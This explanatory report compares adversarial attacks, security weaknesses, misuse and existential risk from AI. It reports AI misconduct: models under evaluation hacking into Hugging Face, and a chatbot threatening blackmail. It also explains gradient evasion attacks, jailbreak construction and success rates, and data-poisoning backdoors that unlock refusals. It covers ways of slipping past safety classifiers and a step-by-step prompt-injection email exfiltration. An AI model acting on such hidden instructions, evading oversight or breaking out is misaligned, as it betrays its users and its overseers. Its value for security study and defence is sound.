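# Adversarial attacks, security weaknesses and malicious use of AI compared with existential risk

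## The four kinds of risk and how to tell them apart

Researchers use overlapping terms for the serious harms that artificial intelligence (AI) can cause. An adversarial attack tricks or corrupts an AI model. A security weakness is a flaw that gives an attacker a way into an AI system. Malicious use means using a working AI system to harm other people. Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its future potential. These four terms overlap because the first three describe how harm comes about, while existential risk describes how severe it is.

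A model is a computer program that takes an input, such as a photograph or a question, and produces an output, such as a label or an answer. Developers train it by showing it a very large number of examples and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs improve, rather than writing its rules by hand. These numbers are called weights, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Safeguards are the training, filters, monitoring and access rules meant to stop a model from helping to cause harm. An AI system is a model together with the software around it, and an agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human intervention.

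### Four definitions and four cases

An adversarial attack makes a model misbehave or reveal information by deliberately manipulating its inputs or training data, or by sending it a series of queries. In the standard example, from *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017), researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign in a pattern that a passer-by would take for graffiti. They had found the pattern by computer search, using pictures of signs from many distances and angles so that it would work from different viewpoints. An image classifier then labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45" in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames that the team filmed from a moving car. However, the researchers had built the classifier themselves, and it wasn't steering a car.

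Commercial cars were harder to fool. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published sign-hiding attacks on four car models from leading US brands. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, method and car, although against certain functions the attack worked every time. The attacks often failed partly because many commercial systems keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. An attacker who wants to hide a stop sign therefore has to fool the camera at every moment when it might detect the sign. Some newer drones and experimental driving systems have a different weakness because they use models that can read. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) showed that misleading words on a printed sign can steer these systems, because the model treats the words as an instruction.

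A security weakness is a flaw in an AI system, including its software, data, permissions and suppliers, that an attacker can exploit. An attacker might, for example, steal a model's weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the US research organisation RAND, explains why a thief would want them. Training a leading model was already very expensive (reports put GPT-4, an OpenAI model, at $78 million), while running one cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. A thief who has the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the layout of the network, but RAND considered the architecture harder to protect than the weights and thought an attacker might infer it from them. With both, the thief can use the model without restrictions, because the owner's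 monitoring and access rules stay on the owner's servers.

RAND reported in 2024 that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly. The clearer case is LLaMA, a language model from Meta, which appeared on the forum 4chan in 2023. The technology site The Decoder noted at the time that LLaMA matched OpenAI's GPT-3 on scientific benchmarks and in some cases beat it. OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through its own interface, where it could filter what people did with the model, but Meta had no such control over the leaked copies of LLaMA.

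Malicious use (or "misuse" in this report) is the deliberate use of an AI system to harm others, whether or not the person had to break its safeguards. Voice-cloning fraud is one example. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) described one such case. *It sounded like my brother* (Foran, 2026) reported on a woman in Ontario who lost more than $12,000 after a call from someone she took for her brother. In frauds like these, the voice model can do exactly what its makers built it to do, so nobody needs to trick it or break into it.

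Existential risk is, roughly, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The case here is an AI system that nobody can stop, which, unlike the other three cases, has not happened. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, calls this "loss of control": AI systems act outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This would require systems with the ability to undermine human control, some tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gave them the chance, for instance through access to cloud computers on which they could run copies of themselves. Some experts cited in the report find extinction by this route plausible. Others find it implausible because they expect that the abilities will never develop or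 that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first.

### Safety and security

Many writers divide these risks using the older terms "safety" and "security". *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) is the most explicit attempt to define the two terms for AI, and it separates them by intent. It defines AI safety as the property of avoiding unintended harm to people, environments or institutions, despite uncertainty about inputs, goals, training data or the conditions of use. AI security is the property of staying resilient against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations.

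Their account of security has two further parts, both standard in computer security. A security problem needs an asset (something worth protecting, such as the weights), an adversary who means to do harm, and a vulnerability that the adversary can use. And there are three properties to preserve:

- confidentiality, which a thief violates by copying the weights;
- integrity, which an attacker violates by corrupting the training data or fooling the model with a doctored input;
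- availability, which an attacker violates by knocking the service offline.

Lin and colleagues explain why the difference matters with an example in which Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. To catch accidental errors, she attaches a checksum, a short number that anyone can calculate from the message. Bob recalculates it, and if the two numbers differ, he knows that noise has damaged the text. This doesn't stop Eve, who changes the message on purpose and can calculate a new checksum to match. To stop her, Alice has to compute the attached number with a secret key that only she and Bob hold. Unlike noise, Eve adapts to the defence, so passing a test under ordinary conditions may be very weak evidence of how a system fares against an opponent. For example, a self-driving car that is safe in normal traffic can still be open to remote hacking. Conversely, a medical system that keeps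 its records secure can still give biased diagnoses.

The stop sign and the stolen weights both fit clearly under security in this scheme, but the cloned voice is harder to classify. Lin and colleagues place misuse where safety and security meet, and they count deliberate misuse as a security matter because someone intends the harm. But their formal definition of security concerns attacks on an AI system, and a scammer uses an ordinary voice tool to attack a family, without necessarily compromising the tool's confidentiality, integrity or availability.

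Existential risk is also hard to classify by intent. Lin and colleagues put it under safety because they have in mind a powerful system that malfunctions or pursues the wrong objective. This is the more common worry, and it involves misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims or behaves in ways its developers and users did not intend. But Bengio and colleagues point out that a person could also design or instruct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that AI should be free of it. They are very unsure how many people have such motives or could act on them. If someone succeeded, the harm would be intentional, so a division by intent would put the same disaster under security instead of safety.

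Other writers define the two terms differently. Bengio and colleagues use "safety" to mean being unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or malfunction, and "security" to mean resilience to technical interference such as cyberattacks or leaks. By those definitions, the voice scam is a safety problem. Lin and colleagues had objected to the same broad use of "safety" in the previous edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, though they accept that it suits general public discussion. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), from the networking company, also describes the two terms as inconsistently defined. Its own definitions add accountability to the usual three security properties and include ethics, fairness and transparency in safety. None of these usages is wrong, but a reader who sees "safety" in a policy or a budget cannot tell from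 the word alone whether it covers fraud.

### Sorting by cause and sorting by severity

Separating cause from severity clears up much of the confusion. "Adversarial attack", "security weakness" and "malicious use" all concern the cause of harm, while "existential risk" concerns the extent and permanence of harm, whatever its cause. If someone used an AI system to bring about human extinction, the event would be both a case of malicious use and an existential catastrophe, just as a hospital can record the same injury as both a burn and life-threatening.

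Asking whether malicious use or existential risk is the bigger danger is therefore a badly formed question, because malicious use is a cause of harm, existential risk is defined by the size of the harm, and the two can overlap. A better question is how likely each cause is to lead to harm of each size. Malicious use includes crimes as small as a $12,000 fraud, and how much worse it could get is an empirical question. Misalignment also varies widely in severity. Bengio and colleagues mention an early chatbot that threatened to blackmail a user, which was misaligned behaviour but far from a catastrophe.

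Catastrophic and existential risks differ in whether humanity could recover, which the number of deaths alone does not determine. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large-scale harm from which humanity could still recover. An event that killed many millions of people but left the survivors able to rebuild would be catastrophic without being existential. Humanity could also survive and still suffer an existential catastrophe, for example if AI systems permanently took away its ability to decide its own future.

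The three causes also overlap with each other, since they describe different sorts of thing. A security weakness is a condition that can exist for years before anyone exploits it. An adversarial attack is an act, and malicious use is an act in which AI is the instrument. Someone who writes a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and then uses the model's answer to defraud people has committed both an adversarial attack and malicious use. The four kinds do not cover what engineers would call accidents or reliability failures. For example, a diagnostic model that misreads an X-ray because of a smudge on the image does harm with no attacker, no malicious user and no threat to humanity.

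### A sorting test

Four questions are enough to classify most cases. Is there an adversary? Is the AI the target, the tool or the source of the harm? How bad could the harm get? Could people recover and learn from it? The first two questions are about cause, and the last two are about severity.

| Case | Is there an adversary? | Is the AI the target, the tool or the source of harm? | How bad could it get? | Could people recover and learn from it? |
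|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered road sign | Yes | Target | Fatal crashes, more of them if one pattern fools many cars | Yes, although the crash victims may not |
| Stolen weights | Yes | Target, then possibly a tool | Depends on what the model can do | The owner can fix the flaw but cannot recall the copies |
| Cloned voice | Yes | Tool | Serious losses for each victim, multiplied by the number of victims | Yes |
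| AI system nobody can stop | Not necessarily | Source, or a tool if someone directed it | Up to human extinction | Perhaps not |

The stolen weights are the hardest of the four to classify. The theft is irreversible, as an existential catastrophe would be, but the permanent loss is one company's control over one file. LLaMA's leak, for example, did not cause an existential catastrophe. The severity of a theft depends on the model's abilities and on what the thief does next, so the same security flaw can differ in severity from one year's model to the next.

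Whether people can learn from a failure matters as well as whether they can recover from it, because learning affects how they can deal with the risk. After researchers attacked road signs, others tried the attacks on real cars and found out which designs resist them. Families can adopt a safe word after hearing about a scam call to someone else. Such trial and error requires someone to be around afterwards to make the correction. For an AI system that nobody can stop, the precautions would have to work before the first full-scale failure, and the evidence for them would have to come from smaller incidents and laboratory tests.

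One such incident shows why it helps to answer the questions separately. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models, while under evaluation, had hacked into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI technology. Fatimah's (2026) headline, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, suggests a loss of control. The cause resembles one, because the AI was the source of the harm and OpenAI's account described no outside criminal directing it. For Hugging Face it was a cyberattack like any other, and the models got in through security weaknesses. The severity was limited to a break-in at one company, and OpenAI was able to promise support for a joint investigation afterwards. Only five months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had written that AI systems showed early signs of the abilities relevant to loss of control, mostly in laboratory settings. The break-in was nowhere near an existential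 catastrophe, but it provided some evidence of those abilities outside the laboratory.

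## How adversarial attacks on models work

Adversarial attacks exploit the way models learn from examples instead of following written rules. An attacker can search for inputs that make a model behave in ways its developers did not want, or slip in training examples that teach it the wrong thing.

### Stage, goal, access and knowledge

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a widely used taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. During training, an attacker might control some of the data, its labels, the model's weights or the code. After deployment, the attacker usually acts through the model's inputs.

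An attacker may aim to violate availability, integrity or confidentiality (which the taxonomy calls privacy), the three security properties described earlier. For generative models, which produce text or images, Vassilev and colleagues add misuse as a fourth goal because developers now build in protections that some attackers want to get around.

| Attack | Stage | Goal | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
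| Evasion | Deployment | Wrong output | Control of an input |
| Jailbreak | Deployment | Forbidden output | Ability to send prompts |
| Poisoning | Training | Wrong output or an unusable model | Control of some training data |
| Backdoor | Training, then deployment | Wrong output on a chosen signal | Control of some training data and of later inputs |
| Membership inference, data extraction | Deployment | Private information | Ability to send queries |

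An attacker's knowledge of the system ranges from complete, in a "white-box" attack, to little more than what they can learn by sending queries and reading the replies, in a "black-box" attack. The stop-sign stickers came from a white-box attack, because the researchers had built the classifier themselves. Few real attackers know that much, but defenders still run white-box tests because a system that withstands an attacker with full knowledge should also withstand one who knows less.

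### Evasion

An evasion attack changes an input so that a trained model gets it wrong. Suppose that x is a picture, written as a list of pixel brightnesses, and y is its correct label. The loss, L(x, y), is a number that measures how wrong the model's output is. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the weights. The attacker leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by adjusting the picture, adding a list of small changes δ (one for each pixel), none of them larger than a limit ε:

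maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

The limit keeps the altered picture close enough to the original that a person would still give it the right label. Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a large network, because the loss depends on the pixels in a very complicated way. But close to the original picture the loss behaves almost like a straight-line function of each pixel, and its gradient shows how fast it rises or falls as each pixel gets brighter. If the straight-line approximation held exactly, the best attack would move every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

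δ = ε × sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

This one-step method is usually called the fast gradient sign method. It uses only the sign of each gradient because every pixel has the same limit on how much it can change, and changing a pixel by less than that limit would waste some of the allowed change. The attacker needs only one gradient calculation, which takes about as much computation as one training step on that picture.

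The approximation gets worse as the picture moves away from its starting point, so a stronger attack takes many smaller steps. It moves each pixel by a small amount α, recalculates the gradient at the new picture, pulls back any pixel that has drifted more than ε from its original value, and repeats:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α × sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

Here "clip" stands for the pulling back. Researchers call this iterated form projected gradient descent, and it became the usual way to test defences of image classifiers.

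It may seem odd that invisible changes can have a large effect. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy, who proposed the one-step method in 2014, explained it with a linear model, one that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Take a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, which gives 10,000 inputs with brightness between 0 and 1. Let the weights have an average absolute value of 0.01, and let ε be 0.01, a hundredth of the brightness range. Changing one pixel by ε moves the score by only about 0.0001. However, the attacker chooses the direction of every change to match the sign of its weight, so all 10,000 effects add up:

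0.01 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 1

If the model answers "stop sign" whenever the score is above zero, the attacker can now change the answer for any stop sign picture that scored less than 1. Random noise of the same size would do far less, because about half of the changes would push the score up and half would push it down. With weights of equal size, the typical net shift would be about 0.01, a hundredth of the attacker's. A model can therefore be very steady under random noise and still fail against an attacker, much as a checksum catches random errors but not deliberate forgery. The effect also grows with the number of inputs, so at the same average weight, a picture with four times as many pixels would allow a shift of 4.

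Attackers who cannot see a model's weights cannot compute its gradient directly. They can estimate it by sending many slightly different queries, or build the attack on a substitute model and hope it transfers to the real one.

The limit ε is partly a mathematical convenience. The stickers on the stop sign were plainly visible and would have gone unnoticed only because people ignore graffiti. The formula fits language even less well, since a word can't be changed by a small numerical amount such as 0.01. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues note in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that small changes in wording can change a language model's behaviour in large and unpredictable ways, and they found that gradient methods were still unreliable on text. People attacking language models mostly search over whole prompts instead.

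### Jailbreaks

Developers usually train a language model on a huge body of text, then train it to answer helpfully and refuse certain requests. The refusal training consists largely of examples, and it leaves gaps for at least three reasons.

The first is that the refusal examples cover a much smaller range of languages, notations, document formats and styles than the model's original training text. The model may therefore understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse requests in that form. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from published papers and online communities. Even with strict rules about which blocks could go together, these gave more than 100 million combinations. A developer can train against only some of them.

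Refusal also competes with other behaviours the model has learned, such as following instructions, staying in a role and completing a half-finished document. Many jailbreaks set up a situation in which these behaviours make the model more likely to answer. Developers cannot simply remove these behaviours, because ordinary users rely on them.

Finally, the text of a request often doesn't reveal what the person intends. If someone planning a shooting asks how to get a gun and doesn't mention the plan, the question looks the same as a legal buyer's. But a model that refused everything that could conceivably do harm would be useless. *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The paper points out that a model that refused all such requests would get the top score if only refusals counted, so the index also measures how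 often a model answers harmless requests on the same subjects, although it gives more weight to refusals.

Researchers worry most about universal jailbreaks, techniques that work on most of the harmful questions in a field, because an attacker doesn't need a new one for every step of a project. However, jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this effect at the AI company Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 49% under one jailbreak and 32.3% under another. This loss of accuracy hinders an attacker who needs correct technical detail, but it may be temporary. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which the loss disappears as models become more capable.

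### Poisoning and backdoors

In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with a model's training data. Developers train language models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish, and often get later training examples from outside contractors. In the most studied form of poisoning, the attacker plants a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase, and then does what the attacker wanted. Ordinary testing can easily miss a backdoor because the testers don't know the trigger.

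Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of a model's training data to poison it. Large models would then be safer, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to supply more of it. One earlier study poisoned 0.1% of the training data, which would be 260 million tokens for a model trained on 260 billion.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They trained half of the models on about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio that uses computing power efficiently, and the rest, all from the two smallest sizes, on half or twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each document contained a snippet of normal text,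 then the trigger, then gibberish, to train the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data. One possible reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the smaller share of poisoned text.

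The team chose gibberish because it is easy to measure during training, though a backdoor that only produces gibberish is of little use to an attacker. They found the same dependence on the number of poisoned examples in two other settings. In one, the trigger made a partly trained model switch from English to German. In the other, they poisoned the later training stage in which a model learns to refuse harmful requests, and the trigger made it comply with requests it otherwise refused. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. The largest of these models was still much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the figure of 250 may not apply to them. Still, the results are strong evidence against the idea that size alone protects a model.

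Adding clean data to a poisoned training set can even strengthen the attack. The simplest demonstration in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) used a small classifier of handwritten digits. The team added a white patch to the corner of 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". The training set also contained correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The trained model classified a patched 5, 6, 8 or 9 as a "7" only 9.8% of the time. When the team added 9,000 clean, correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 to the training set, the rate rose to 60.5%.

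In the first training set, every picture of a digit from 0 to 4 had both a patch and the label "7", so the model could learn to predict the label from the digit's shape and ignore the patch. The added pictures showed the same digits without a patch and with the right labels, so only the patch could account for the "7". Clarke and colleagues suggest that a simple regression model with the same logic may also explain their other results.

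Some of those results are for language models. The team told one model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, for a user named Michael. A second copy of the model, trained on these poisoned lists alone, never answered in German. When the team mixed in 100,000 lists that the same model had written without the German instruction, for other users or for no named user, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone did not produce the effect, and using twenty times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4% German answers. The team saw a weaker form of the same pattern with data that made a model misaligned.

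The two experiments used clean data at different stages, so this result does not necessarily contradict the finding that later clean training weakens a backdoor. Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data after the poison had taken effect, while Clarke and colleagues mixed it with the poison. The clean data in Clarke and colleagues' experiment had the strongest effect when it closely resembled the poison in task and format. A developer could therefore test a suspicious batch of data on its own, find nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by adding clean data.

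### Privacy attacks

Models can also leak information about their training data. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training set. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with a certain disease, for example, anyone who can show that a neighbour's record was in the training set learns that the neighbour has been diagnosed with that disease.

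The attack works because a model often fits its training examples better than new ones. The attacker submits the record and guesses that it was in the training data if the model's confidence in the right answer is above some threshold. To choose the threshold, the attacker can train similar models on their own data and compare the confidence of those models on records they were and weren't trained on. The attack is weak if the model has learned only general patterns, and stronger if it has memorised individual cases.

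Extraction goes further, because the attacker recovers the training data itself. A language model learns to predict the next token, and it can do so by memorising some passages, especially those that appear many times in the training text. An attacker can generate a large amount of text, perhaps starting from likely opening words, and pick out the passages to which the model assigns unusually high probability. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish this from reconstruction, in which the attacker infers the content or features of training records, and from attacks on the model's own privacy, in which the attacker tries to learn its weights or design through queries.

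Vassilev and colleagues note that a model can leak its training data through its answers even if the data was encrypted during training. To reduce this risk, developers can remove duplicates and sensitive records before training. They can also use differential privacy, which adds carefully measured noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the result, though this usually makes the model less accurate.

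### Training against attacks and filtering them out

The main defence against evasion is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model while training it. With θ for the weights, the aim is:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

The average runs over the training examples. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem from before. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the developer minimizes the loss on the worst nearby version of each picture. In practice, the developer takes a batch of pictures, runs the iterated attack against the current weights, updates the weights on the attacked pictures with their correct labels, and repeats with the next batch. If the attack takes ten steps, each round needs about eleven gradient calculations instead of one.

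Adversarial training has to generate new attacks as the model trains, because the most damaging changes to an input depend on the model's current weights. A model can learn to resist earlier attacks without becoming robust in general. According to Nasr and colleagues, only this form of adversarial training has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used in training. For example, training against invisible changes to pixels doesn't guarantee robustness to stickers. For language, there isn't even an obvious set of "nearby" prompts to search for the most damaging one.

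Another approach leaves the model unchanged and adds classifiers around it. An input classifier checks the user's prompt, an output classifier checks the model's answer, and either can stop the exchange. Cunningham and colleagues describe how attackers got past an earlier version of Anthropic's system. Some split a harmful request into pieces that looked harmless separately. Others had the model disguise its answer, sometimes so that it made no sense without the question.

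Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt while the model is still writing. This was more robust but took about 50% more computation to run than the earlier version. To reduce the computation, the team added a simple first check called a linear probe. The probe takes the numbers that the model computes internally while writing, multiplies them by learned weights and adds them up to estimate how likely the exchange is to be harmful. Since the model has to compute those numbers anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system used a weighted combination of the two scores to decide whether to refuse. The final system needed about one-fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier alone, and in a month-long trial on real traffic it flagged only 0.05% of queries for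 refusal.

Anthropic then paid people to attack it. They made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They found one serious vulnerability, defined as an attack that got answers to more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nobody found a universal jailbreak that got answers to all eight.

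These are good results, but the counts are small. The earlier system had 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to reveal between three and four, so finding only one could partly be luck. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the paid programme, using automated tools and considerable effort, found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version that had survived its own paid testing.

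### Attackers who adapt

Cryptographers can often prove that a system is secure under stated assumptions. Vassilev and colleagues note that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning methods, so developers adopt defences because they seem to work in tests. This makes the quality of the tests very important, but many developers had tested their defences only against a fixed list of known attacks, which doesn't show whether the defences would stop new ones.

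Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Some defences were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page take over a model that reads it. The team used four methods: following gradients, training another language model to write better attacks, an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrote the most promising prompts, and a public competition with more than 500 participants. For each defence, they used only the methods most likely to succeed.

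| Kind of defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO) | Adds instructions or markers to the prompt | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks (Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign) | Teaches the model to resist examples prepared by set methods | 96% to 100% |
| Detectors (Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard) | Flags suspicious text with a separate classifier | 71% for PIGuard, above 90% for the others |
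| Hidden checks (MELON, Data Sentinel) | Runs a test whose details the attacker supposedly doesn't know | 76% for MELON, or 95% if the attacker knew the method; Data Sentinel failed in every case |

Some of the same defences had seemed strong when tested on fixed lists of attacks. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of attacks, and MetaSecAlign 2%. On a subset of the tasks, the human participants together broke every defence, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

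The study gave the attackers plenty of computing power and let the automated search against the detectors use the detectors' confidence scores, which a real service might hide. Nasr and colleagues defend these generous conditions as normal practice in security, where a defence should hold even if the opponent knows how it works. They were testing whether the defences could be broken at all, and the attacks clearly showed that they could. They did not study what resources another attacker would need.

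### The newest results and the attacker's cost

More recent tests of commercial models show large differences between companies. In June and July 2026, Timm and colleagues ran 1,500 jailbreaks against leading models, 1,000 assembled at random from building blocks and 500 chosen by an experienced tester. They first tried each jailbreak on a small sample of harmful requests, then tried those that worked well on larger samples. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one of five fields, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

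For Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, 63 of the random jailbreaks and 385 of the expert's were universal. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 18 and 231. The team found no universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Those two results show resistance to common, ready-made attacks, but all of the jailbreaks were static, meaning nobody revised them in response to the model's replies. The results therefore don't meet the standard of Nasr and colleagues, and Timm and colleagues call their own test a minimum.

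Another test makes Fable 5 look less secure. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) ran an automated attacker for days and counted every answer that at least four of five AI judges rated harmful. It recorded 1,315 such answers from Claude Opus 4.8 and 620 from Fable 5. The next minor version, Fable 5.1, gave 1,282 even though it faced only half as many families of attack. These results are consistent with the FAR.AI result, since a model can give hundreds of harmful answers in a long campaign without having a single weakness that works on three-quarters of requests. But the comparison with version 5.1 suggests that robustness can fall from one release to the next.

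The latest figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by the AI security company Gray Swan. In its November 2026 tests, jailbreak attempts seeking help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9% and 6.2%. In a public competition the same month, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against the most resistant of 24 models to 11.4% against the least resistant.

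An attacker who keeps trying can succeed even when each attempt is unlikely to work. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once within about 6 tries on the easiest model in the competition and about 230 on the hardest. Real attempts aren't independent, so the true numbers could be lower, because attackers learn from their failures, or higher, because companies can close accounts that keep sending suspicious requests.

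A defence that can be broken may still be worth having, because it raises the attacker's cost. Many would-be criminals have little skill or patience, and even a modest obstacle should stop some of them. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, calling detectors useful but limited, since they stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers. With Timm and colleagues' tools, finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the cost varied more than a hundredfold across all the models. Attackers without those tools would face different costs, but the models would probably rank similarly.

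The reply is weaker when attackers are determined, or when the harm is so severe that even one success is too many. Attacks can also take very little effort in practice. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports on covert tests by the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress. The office got a feasible plan for a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid from each of the four chatbots in under 12 hours.

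Attackers don't all have to find their own jailbreaks. Once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, others can use it with almost no effort or expense until the company blocks it. Attackers can also choose the weakest model that is good enough for their purpose. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 98% to 100% of cases, and that a public jailbreak for the previous version still worked unchanged. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write most of the hundreds of harmful requests they needed for their own leaderboard.

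## Security weaknesses in the systems around models

Besides a model, an AI product contains ordinary software, user accounts, stored files and services from other companies. An attacker who gets in through one of these may not have to fool the model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers in early 2026 were targeting the software that connects models to other systems, and had found no breakthrough method of defeating the leading models' own defences.

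### The path of a request

Something can go wrong at each step when an AI agent handles a request. Suppose an employee asks an office assistant to find a supplier's latest quote and book a call about it. The model reaches the mailbox and calendar only through a surrounding program, the agent wrapper. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, describes how the wrapper sends the model the request and a list of available tools. The model replies by naming a tool, such as a mailbox search. The wrapper runs the search and returns the result to the model without notifying the user. This repeats until the model has what it needs for a final answer.

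| Point on the path | What it contributes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User | The request | Someone with a stolen login makes the request, or a real user tries a jailbreak |
| Retrieved documents | Emails, files, web pages | A stranger has hidden instructions in one of them |
| Model | The choice of the next step | It follows the hidden instructions, or makes a destructive mistake unprompted |
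| Tools | The ability to act | A tool has more access than the task needs, or its own description contains hostile instructions |
| Stored data | Past conversations, notes, settings | A thief copies it, or an attacker plants a note that steers later sessions |
| Outside suppliers | The model, software packages, add-ons | A supplier leaks or misuses data, or passes on software that someone has tampered with |

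Even simple products involve many parties. Rescorla gives the example of a program that transcribes medical visits. It can involve the patient, the clinic, the transcription company, the company that made the model and the company that stores the health records, though the patient may have chosen only the clinic.

Stored data can turn a single successful attack into a lasting one. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes attackers who plant malicious configuration files, which an agent then loads and trusts in every later session. Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026, and that one of the four methods was to poison an agent's memory.

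### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

Prompt injection works because a model cannot reliably distinguish its user's instructions from those hidden in a document. The software around the model can separate the user's words from an email's, but the model receives both as a single stream of tokens. Developers put markers between the parts, but these are also input. The model has only learned to take them into account, so nothing forces it to treat the words after a marker as data.

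Databases once had a similar problem. A website would paste whatever a visitor typed in the "name" box into a database command, so a visitor could type a command instead of a name. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the name separately, so that the database never runs the name as code. Language models can't separate instructions from data this way, because they interpret everything they read by the same learned process. Users also sometimes want the model to take instructions from a document, such as when they ask it to "work through the attached checklist".

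Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (a system card is the safety report that accompanies a model) gives an example of an attack by email. Step by step, it would work like this:

1. The attacker sends an email with invisible text that tells the assistant to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address.
2. The user asks the assistant to summarise the inbox, and the wrapper fetches the emails, including the hostile one.
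3. The model reads the request and the emails together. If it takes the hidden text for an instruction, it asks the wrapper to collect the messages and send them.
4. The wrapper checks whether the assistant has permission to read and send mail. It does, so the wrapper carries out both actions.
5. The user gets an ordinary summary.

The wrapper has worked as designed, and nobody has stolen a password. The theft requires access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send data out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", and removing any one of the three stops the theft. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without knowing anything about their owners.

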